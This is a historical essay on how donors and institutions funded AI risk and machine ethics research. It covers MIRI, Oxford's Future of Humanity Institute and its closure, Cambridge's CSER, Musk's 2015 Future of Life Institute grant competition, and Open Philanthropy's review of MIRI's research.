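With about 7 billion people alive, reducing the risk of human extinction by one in a billion would save seven lives on average, not counting future generations. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve a reduction of that size.

Karnofsky replied that he didn't object to small probabilities as such, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he were confident in the numbers. He objected to acting on a story with no serious evidence behind it just because he couldn't think of a probability low enough to dismiss it. Beckstead answered that someone who can't name an exact probability may still be confident that it exceeds some minimum.

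Beckstead's answer is a better argument for taking the risk seriously than for funding a particular charity. Another reader had asked what would happen if an organisation trying to prevent extinction caused it instead, and by 2012 Karnofsky believed that any effect the institute had would be to increase the risk. If a charity is about as likely to do vast harm as vast good, the size of the stakes gives donors no reason to fund it.

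The institute's leaders didn't defend the supporters' argument. Its staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that others might use such reasoning on the institute's behalf but that they themselves did not, and Muehlhauser held that the chance of a large impact was not tiny. Some of the institute's donors may have relied on the argument anyway.

Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund for later use. He thought the institute would do better with less money than it had, partly because losing donations would give it a reason to improve. But he considered the general cause promising and planned to investigate it further.

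### What the institute changed

Many of the improvements had begun before Karnofsky published. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled that one of his first projects as an intern in 2011 was helping to write the institute's first strategic plan, which took him over a hundred hours. The institute hired a director of development that September, consolidated its bank accounts and had three or four people check them regularly. When Muehlhauser became director and called the advisers, most of them told him something like "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!"

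The larger changes came in 2012 and early 2013. The institute moved its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. It sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. According to a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), the staff were organising workshops for technical researchers, and Yudkowsky was next to write up open problems in Friendly AI. These changes addressed the complaint that the institute did too little research, although Muehlhauser's appointment probably explains them better than the critique does.

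Yudkowsky gave the donors some of the credit for the institute's survival. He wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run it, that the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either, and that it lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because "the funding was available nonetheless". An NSF grant would have run out, and he would have had to justify a new one. Thiel and the others kept giving, which saved the institute but also let it put off basic management for about a decade.

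### Later donors

MIRI has since come to depend much more on people who made money from cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve contributors of at least $500,000 each, and five of them are cryptocurrency investors or developers: Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum; Jed McCaleb, developer of Ripple and Stellar; and three anonymous Ethereum investors, the latest of whom gave in 2026. Thiel's foundation, Tallinn and Evans are still on the list, along with Open Philanthropy, which began giving in 2016. The number of small donors has also grown, and MIRI had counted 4,488 distinct donors by late 2024. Large gifts still arrive irregularly. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, MIRI took in $1.53 million in 2024 but had $16.5 million in assets. It spent $6.51 million that year, about 13 times what it spent in 2011.

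## University centres in Oxford and Cambridge

Thiel and Tallinn could give money directly to the people they wanted to support, but donations for AI risk research at Oxford or Cambridge went to the university, which employed the staff and applied its own rules on hiring and spending. The arrangement gave the researchers academic posts and affiliation with a famous university.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the older centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), in 2005. He had been writing since at least 2001 about "existential risks", those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and he counted machine intelligence among them. Tallinn helped to found the Cambridge centre in 2012.

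### James Martin's gift

James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned futurist, was a large donor to Oxford. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history based partly on interviews with former staff, Bostrom heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to pay for research on the future, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. Martin's money set up the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which paid for FHI's first three years.

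FHI would have struggled to start any other way. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, wrote in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that academic funders prefer research with a track record and a clear home in one discipline. FHI had neither. The Oxford Martin School made a similar complaint about funding councils and called itself a "kickstarter" for experimental research. NSF had used its small exploratory grants for much the same purpose when it funded the Hartford group.

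The table combines Sandberg's figures with announcements by FHI and the Oxford Martin School. It leaves out a £1 million award, funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, that FHI and the Cambridge centre shared in 2015.

| Years | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | Founding and general work |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
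| 2012–2014 | A private donor | £225,000 | Supplement to the same programme |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | Risks from insurers' models |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 | Donations |
| Awarded 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions about catastrophic risks |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1,620,452 | General support |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £88,922 | Hiring a head of biosecurity |
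| 2018 | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Up to £13.3 million | Expansion |

The School's first grants came to about £200,000 a year, less than the Singularity Institute was spending by 2011. It isn't clear whether the School's direct funding ended in 2012, as Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says, or in 2015, the date given in the School's 2018 announcement of the Open Philanthropy gift.

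### Other people's questions

Bostrom had three salaried researchers in the early years, and they couldn't work only on catastrophes. Their first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of human enhancement, in which FHI and another Oxford centre covered cognitive enhancement. Sandberg recalled that the researchers wrote what they had promised the EU while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about. He also quoted someone at FHI who explained that its work was so scattered because, without enough unrestricted money, "we have to chase academic funding pots".

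Amlin's funding was also for work on a specific problem. Insurers tend to rely on the same few mathematical models of disasters. If every insurer on a coast prices hurricane cover with one model, and that model underestimates how often hurricanes happen, they will all charge too little and a single storm could bankrupt them together. FHI studied this risk with Amlin and produced a scoring system for it in 2015. Sandberg thought the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford group.

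These two grants are the clearest cases in FHI's history of funders steering its research, and in both cases they steered it away from AI. Funding that let Bostrom choose his own topics mattered more for AI risk. In 2009 he began a book about existential risks in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). By January 2011 he had an early manuscript to circulate at a conference in Oxford, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind also spoke. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

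Nobody had given FHI a large sum for AI research when Bostrom started writing *Superintelligence*. The book became a bestseller, Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and FHI's income rose sharply afterwards.

### Public money for AI risk

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, awarded Bostrom €2 million in August 2015. Oxford Martin School announced the grant in *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). The grant was several times what the US Army had paid Arkin.

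The project was about the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that society should hold back a technology that might be catastrophic until scientists know more. Bostrom pointed out that finding out more can be dangerous. For example, a laboratory might make a virus more infectious to learn how bad a natural version could be, and the virus might escape. The principle also doesn't help when people disagree about values, such as how much they owe to future generations. He proposed to develop better rules and test them on three cases. According to CORDIS, these were geoengineering, biotechnology that could be misused, and "automation and machine intelligence".

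Some of the money went to AI risk research. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* lists a paper by Bostrom on policy for superintelligent AI, a workshop on value alignment, and a long report by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler offered a different account of how AI might develop, as a collection of systems that each do a limited job, which somewhat resembles Karnofsky's "tool AI". The team was also studying windfall clauses, which are promises by AI companies to share any enormous profits. Other parts of the project concerned nuclear war and dangerous biological knowledge.

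This means the two fields can't be divided neatly into one with public funding and one with private. But the public money came late, when the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was ten years old and Bostrom had a bestseller and a post at Oxford, which hosted the grant. Yudkowsky had no such post or institution behind him, and it is hard to see how he could have competed for such an award. Bostrom was also already working on the subject before the ERC funded him, and FHI said the grant would let the team "continue their work on existential risk".

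According to Sandberg, 60 per cent of FHI's income between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. This breakdown leaves out public funding through ENHANCE and the ERC, possibly because he counted only FHI's core funding.

### Tallinn's seed money at Cambridge

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. They announced it before it had offices or long-term funding. Tallinn's donation then paid to set it up, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became its founding executive director. Unlike Tallinn, who funded a centre he had co-founded, James Martin had given to a school that housed many groups besides Bostrom's.

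The next donors were also individuals. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz added to Tallinn's seed funding. Elenowitz managed a fund for investors in new companies. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. He gave to the causes that his own research suggested were most important.

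Charitable foundations followed. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported a CSER project on extreme technological risk, which covered biological and environmental dangers as well as AI. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* expresses the hope that the work will reduce the risk of humanity "being wiped out by its own technological success". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with money from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. It brought together researchers from Cambridge and FHI to work solely on AI.

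The ERC and Templeton each funded AI risk research as one part of a project on dangerous technologies in general. That framing probably helped, because a panel that doubted superhuman AI was possible could still see the point of studying engineered diseases. It probably also helped that a professor at Oxford or Cambridge was a familiar sort of applicant.

### What Oxford supplied and what it cost

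Oxford gave FHI the kind of standing that Karnofsky had found lacking at the Singularity Institute. FHI's researchers produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, though some had more to do with grants than with FHI's main interests. They later published at AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety was a real science. At least eight people from FHI spoke to the British parliament. From 2018, FHI also funded doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology, which would have been hard for an independent charity to do in the same way.

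Being part of Oxford limited whom FHI could hire. Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so it had to choose people whose work those academics could recognise. According to Sandberg, it was "nearly impossible" to appoint a senior researcher whose subject belonged in another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic record. FHI also had to pay new staff on Oxford's scales. Because the university made it hard to dismiss people, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them.

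Getting access to grant money was slow as well. FHI's staff invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a project forecasting the spread of Covid-19, found a donor willing to pay to expand the forecasts worldwide. According to Ough, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

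These problems became more serious as FHI grew. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called the Open Philanthropy donation the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. Open Philanthropy immediately committed £6 million and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. FHI reached about 40 people, but the faculty could process only a limited number of appointments and then stopped them, so much of the money remained unspent. In 2021 FHI's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

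### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

In 2020 the philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It allowed occasional exceptions, but FHI couldn't replace the researchers who left. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and every former staff member Ough interviewed thought the restrictions were meant to stifle their work.

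The university said much less. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quotes a second statement, in which a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

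The university and FHI agree that the faculty could not handle an institute of this size and kind, but they disagree about whether it tried. The university has published too little to settle the question.

FHI had made its relations with the university harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some of its offences were trivial, such as using Gmail, travelling without risk assessments and leaving the faculty to pay for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, made a more serious complaint when he resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg conceded much of this, writing that FHI had not invested enough in university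 politics and had several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages.

A scandal also damaged FHI near the end. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it believed his apology was sincere. The email can't have caused the freeze, which had begun more than two years before he published it. The scandal may have made the faculty less willing to rescue FHI, although Bostrom says the university told him it played no part in the closure.

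Open Philanthropy's money could not keep FHI open, because the faculty controlled appointments. The Singularity Institute, by contrast, had survived a decade of weak management because Thiel and others kept giving. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked the head of the university to give FHI more independence, but staff told Ough that the request was badly received.

FHI's senior staff considered several options, including moving to the physics faculty or one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university as the governance team had done. But they were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

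Ough suggested comparing FHI with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018 to study how to do the most good. The institute asked similarly large questions but published in a more conventional academic way, and it had outlasted FHI in the same faculty. This seemed to show that FHI's style was the problem, but the institute closed too, at the end of July 2025, and its own account gives no reason.

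## The 2015 grant competition paid for by Elon Musk

In January 2015 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run charity near Boston started in 2014. Tallinn was one of its founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark was its president. FLI spent the money on a grant competition much like NSF's, with a published call, expert reviewers and yearly reports. The winners included machine ethicists and some of the best-known computer scientists in AI.

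### From a conference to a call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico that month on the future of AI. It also published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter, as did the founders of DeepMind. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* says this agreement moved Musk to give. He was already worried about AI and had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so the letter probably did less to change his mind than to show him that there were respectable researchers to fund.

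FLI issued its call for proposals soon afterwards, with a document on research priorities. FLI wanted AI systems that "do what we want them to do", and said that AI researchers had until then worked on techniques without regard to their purpose. Researchers could apply for a project grant of up to three years or for money to open a centre on policy and forecasting. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's account of the competition, describes it as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. "AI safety" covered both AI risk research and work on making ordinary AI systems reliable, and some applicants said they couldn't tell what was eligible.

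By the end of March FLI had about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015), and it planned to spend $6 million. Reviewers picked roughly the strongest quarter, and those applicants had until 17 May to write full proposals. A panel made the final choices in late June, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. It put the total at about $7 million, though the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the figure as $6.5 million.

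### Small budgets

Musk's gift required FLI to pay out $2 million in each of three years. Each short project made it harder to spend the full budget, because it drew only on the first year's money. A one-year project costing $150,000 would take the whole amount from the first year, whereas a three-year project costing the same would take $50,000 from each year. Howie Lempel, the Open Philanthropy programme officer who followed the competition, helped to fit about ten projects into the schedule.

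FLI also capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 15 per cent. It urged finalists to ask for less money, telling them to expect a much higher success rate at $250,000 than at $500,000, and a higher one still at $100,000. Many of the winning projects received about $60,000 a year for three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost more than that.

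The small budgets may have affected what the winners studied. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy's staff suspected that this was partly because of pressure on budgets, which they thought also helped explain why relatively little of the winning work involved deep learning, the training of large neural networks. But nobody asked the applicants why they had withdrawn. If the staff were right, FLI unintentionally steered the research away from one of the most active parts of AI.

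### Open Philanthropy's contribution

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Lempel and Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Open Philanthropy set the final amount at the June meeting so that all the proposals the panel thought strongest could be funded.

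Open Philanthropy was thinking about the growth of the field as much as the extra projects. Good applicants who lost might give up on AI safety, which most of them had been asked to consider for the first time. Open Philanthropy didn't claim to know which lines of research would matter, so it welcomed the variety of the proposals. It accepted that the research might be useless.

The contribution also gave Open Philanthropy some influence over the selection. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but wasn't certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. It also estimated that about eight of the 37 winners would not have received grants without its money, unless the panel had cut other awards to make room.

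Many of the people involved already knew one another. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy, which disclosed these ties and was hardly disinterested, thought the panel had judged proposals on quality without favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety groups.

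### The winners by subject

The largest award, $1.5 million, was more than a fifth of the money and went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. He proposed to work out what governments and companies should do about superhuman AI before anyone could build it. He pointed to nuclear fission, where policy had often come after the technology, and argued that safety strategies for AI might take decades to put in place.

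The table sorts all 37 awards by their main subject, although several would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Awards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, secure or explainable AI | 9 | Thomas Dietterich on systems that notice unfamiliar situations; Manuela Veloso on robots that explain their actions |
| Economics, law, weapons and research ethics | 6 | Michael Wellman on trading programs and financial crashes; Heather Roff on human control of weapons |
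| Very capable or self-modifying AI | 5 | Benja Fallenstein of MIRI on systems that don't resist correction |
| Building ethics into machines | 4 | Francesca Rossi ($275,000); Vincent Conitzer ($200,000) |
| Learning what people want | 4 | Stuart Russell on inferring preferences from behaviour |
| Forecasting and setting priorities | 4 | Katja Grace on when human-level AI might arrive ($49,310) |
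| Workshops, training and conferences | 4 | Wendell Wallach's workshops ($180,000); Moshe Vardi's meeting on the future of work ($69,000) |
| Policy centre | 1 | Bostrom ($1,500,000) |

The four awards for workshops, training and conferences came to $448,807. That leaves about $5 million for the 32 research projects, or an average of roughly $150,000 each. Some awards were much smaller. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her award and $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

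### Machine ethics under the safety label

Four of the research projects were machine ethics in substance. Rossi and Conitzer both proposed to build moral principles into software. Daniel Weld wanted to give planning programs social norms that people could trust them not to break knowingly. Kaj Sotala planned to use deep learning to teach machines moral concepts. Weld aimed to prevent harmful side effects when a program pursues its goal. AI risk researchers shared this concern, so his project could be counted under either field.

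Wallach and Peter Asaro, who had both consulted on the Navy-funded Cal Poly report, also won awards, but neither proposed to build a moral machine. Wallach planned three workshops at the Hastings Center for researchers who were working on related problems without knowing of one another. Asaro proposed to study who should be liable when an autonomous system, such as a shopping assistant, causes harm that its makers couldn't have predicted.

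Rossi, Conitzer and Wallach received a total of $655,000, about six times the first Hartford grant. Private funding for machine ethics was therefore larger than NSF's had been at the start. But the Navy was still a much bigger funder. Its 2014 award for moral competence was $7.5 million, more than all 37 of FLI's winners received combined.

### Rossi's project on group decisions

Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padua, had worked on how programs can represent and combine preferences. *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (Kumar, 2016) describes her plan to study people and machines that make decisions together. She and her partners, a psychologist, a philosopher and two other computer scientists, planned to write basic ethical "laws" as constraints on what a system may do, and to add others that depend on the context. When a system was uncertain, it would keep the risk of breaking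 a law below a limit.

One of their tools was the CP-net, a diagram of conditional preferences such as "if it is raining I would rather take the bus, and otherwise I would rather walk". A second CP-net can rank the same options by how moral they are. In slides on the project, Rossi sketched a way to merge the two, in which preferences count only where they are consistent with the moral ranking.

Suppose three passengers share a self-driving car and vote on the route.

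| Passenger | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | School street | Ring road | Hill road |
| Bo | School street | Hill road | Ring road |
| Cy | Ring road | Hill road | School street |

In an ordinary vote, the school street would win two to one. But lessons are just ending and the street is full of children, so the moral ranking puts it below the other two roads, which tie. The car therefore drops the school street before the vote. Ada and Cy now choose the ring road, which wins.

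Rossi also considered at what stage to apply ethics. Each passenger might apply their own moral rankings before voting, or the group might apply shared principles. This choice matters when passengers disagree about morality as well as about roads. Giving ethics strict priority also has a drawback, since even a trivial moral objection would outweigh any amount of convenience. As with the Hartford programs, somebody has to supply the moral judgements.

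The team published quickly. Rossi's *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* (2015) has the same title as the project and cites *Moral Machines*, the book by Wallach and Allen. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, by Greene, Rossi and colleagues, presented the programme at the 2016 conference of the main American AI association. According to Wright (2016), the paper was among the winners of a competition there for "blue sky" ideas. The award was for a promising plan, and the team was still writing about what it intended to model.

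### Conitzer's project on moral judgement

Conitzer was a computer scientist at Duke University. *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016) lists the award for his project as $200,000. The project began from the complaint that most AI systems consider only the consequences of an action. People also care about rights, promises, intentions, and roles such as being somebody's parent.

An article by the Future of Life Institute illustrates the problem with a child who suddenly cycles in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit the child or swerve into a tree or an oncoming car. A program based only on consequences would compare the likely deaths and injuries. The kind of program Conitzer wanted might also account for the fact that the people in the other car had done nothing to create the danger.

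His team planned to find out which features of a situation matter morally by reading philosophy, surveying people and applying machine learning to their answers. It would then use game theory and voting theory to define those features precisely and weigh them against each other. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues explained why they wanted a general method. Improving a standard planning algorithm helps many applications at once, but moral decisions have no comparable theory, so engineers may have to write ad hoc rules for each application.

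The Duke team also worked on kidney exchanges, in which patients whose relatives are willing but unsuitable donors swap those donors, and an algorithm chooses the swaps. If two sets of swaps would each save three patients, an algorithm that only counts transplants can't choose between them. The team made a game called "Who Should Get the Kidney", which Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* lists among its results. Players' choices in a game like this could show which facts about patients they think should settle such a tie.

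Conitzer hoped that people would compare their own judgements with the program's and notice their biases. This could work for a bias that only some people have. It seems less likely to work for a mistake that nearly everybody makes, because the program learns from human judgements.

The work continued after the FLI grant ended. In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave the team $205,147 to study how AI could improve people's moral judgement, according to Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*. Conitzer later moved to Carnegie Mellon University to run a laboratory on cooperation between AI systems and people, with $3.5 million from two private donors. Musk's money may have drawn Conitzer to these subjects, but he probably would not have stayed with them for years if money had been his only motive.

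### Why established academics took the money

In 2012 Karnofsky complained that few impressive people endorsed the Singularity Institute's views. Dietterich and Rossi, then presidents of two leading AI associations, accepted AI safety grants in 2015, as did Veloso, a past president of one of the associations. Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international funding.

But applicants didn't have to accept MIRI's views. Only about a third of FLI's descriptions of the 32 research projects mentioned AI that would match or surpass people in general ability. André Platzer's project is a good example of the rest, since it didn't depend on believing that superintelligence was possible. He already had a program for proving that machines such as aircraft are safe, and had used it on a system that prevents mid-air collisions. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, records a $200,000 grant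 to extend this kind of work to AI.

That breadth made the label easier to accept but the money's effect harder to judge. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers relabelling their existing work as AI safety without changing it. It also thought that eight of the grants had gone to people or groups within effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway. But it counted nine promising projects that seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition, and four others that looked especially good for the field's growth. It had low confidence in these judgements because it hadn't studied the projects in depth.

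FLI reported that by April 2017 the grants had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the winners had organised or attended 87 workshops. Government funders had also begun to take an interest. An NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued for putting language like FLI's into one of NSF's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the competition had contributed to this interest.

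## Open Philanthropy and its grants to alignment research

Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million to the 2015 competition, a small sum by its later standards. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, a young AI laboratory in San Francisco, and by 2025 it was giving several times as much to AI safety as any other philanthropic funder. Its staff also published long explanations of some early grants, which show how they evaluated research that few people felt qualified to judge.

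### The donors and their adviser

Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, says the couple have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes and had given away over $4 billion with its help by late 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

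In a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky said that the organization had spent its early years choosing causes and that 2016 was its first year of large-scale giving. It made over $100 million in grants that year, not counting gifts to GiveWell's recommended charities. Only a small part of that went to AI risk.

Moskovitz and Tuna relied on Karnofsky's staff to find good causes, and Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to the views of individual leaders. So it mattered a good deal that Karnofsky, who in 2012 had advised donors against giving to the Singularity Institute, changed his mind.

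### How Karnofsky came to favour AI risk

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described moving from sceptic to advocate. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, traces his earlier scepticism mainly to an inference about experts. He had assumed that any important topic has a community of people who understand it deeply. Because few people with seemingly relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments, he concluded that the real experts probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state. He guessed that these concerned his own distinction between tools and agents.

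He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, without having concrete reasons to dismiss the questions.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* changed his mind further. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out, thought its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of giving an AI goals that match human values. Many of the book's points seemed new to AI researchers, and Karnofsky saw none of them make a criticism like his tool argument. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that there were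 no strong hidden counterarguments.

He also learned more about how engineers were building AI. With reinforcement learning, it may be easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Large neural networks are hard to inspect, so a program might not be able to show its user how it reached its advice. In 2012 he had thought both difficulties unlikely.

Karnofsky concluded that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. His evidence supports the first claim well. But researchers who have never considered a danger provide no evidence that it is real, so he still had to judge the arguments themselves.

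He had become more willing to do that. He used to distrust any plan that couldn't be improved by trial and error, but reading the history of philanthropy persuaded him that some donors had achieved a lot mainly through reasoning and reflection. He took into account that historians write more about successes, and said he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind. He had also come to see effective altruists as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a "peer group".

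For a while in 2015 he worried that Musk's gift had left the cause with enough money. Later that year he hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field, and came to think that very powerful AI might arrive sooner than he had believed. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 Open Philanthropy thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within 20 years.

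When Open Philanthropy considered funding MIRI in 2016, it wasn't obvious who should review the grant, because no field had the right experts.

### Five results from MIRI

Nick Beckstead, who had debated Pascal's Mugging with Karnofsky in 2010, led the investigation. MIRI worked mainly on what it called agent foundations, a highly theoretical programme on how an advanced AI could reason and make decisions reliably. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. It wanted to see work by newer staff, as a guide to what further hires might contribute, and to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, who was by then one of its technical advisers.

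Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things a reasoner could in principle work out. For example, mathematics already fixes the millionth digit of π, but someone who hasn't calculated it should think 3 and 5 equally likely. An AI that has to predict what a long program will do without running it is in much the same position. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

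"Inductive Coherence" gave a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relations between claims. For example, if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a method for learning from patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π. The simple versions of these methods were incompatible. MIRI's newest result, "logical induction", combined their advantages, but MIRI had not yet written it up. The fourth was "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.

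The fifth result, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, studied a system that reasons about computations like its own. An AI that rewrites its program might try to prove that the new version will reason correctly, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out a fully general way to do this. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a limited version in software for checking proofs. Kumar was continuing the work with one of FLI's 2015 grants.

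### The review

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers for the review: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It found only one suitable outsider for the proof-checking paper. MIRI wanted logical induction kept confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, after hearing a presentation of it.

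Dewey, by now a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plan and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a full day. This was far more scrutiny than the first Hartford grant had received, since NSF had consulted no outside experts.

The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Some thought solutions would be valuable but hard to reach. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

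Most reviewers found the progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy said the reviewed output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It didn't publish the detailed reasoning behind its overall verdict when it made the grant, but it released anonymized outside reviews of the finished papers.

Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, replied to the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One outside reviewer, though enthusiastic about the general area, had written that MIRI's researchers "have no real computer science sensibilities". Soares answered that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that didn't suit established methods, because some might prove easy once somebody tried. Another reviewer objected that an algorithm that searches all possible proofs would take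 far too long to run. Soares agreed, but said that MIRI wanted a theory of ideal reasoning first, and that existing theories described methods no computer could carry out even with unlimited time.

An adviser raised a more basic objection, that real AI systems would reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, it probably won't work well either. He traced the dispute to two other disagreements. He thought it would be harder to align a very capable AI without understanding in principle how it reasons, and he was more hopeful that basic research could influence what kind of AI came first.

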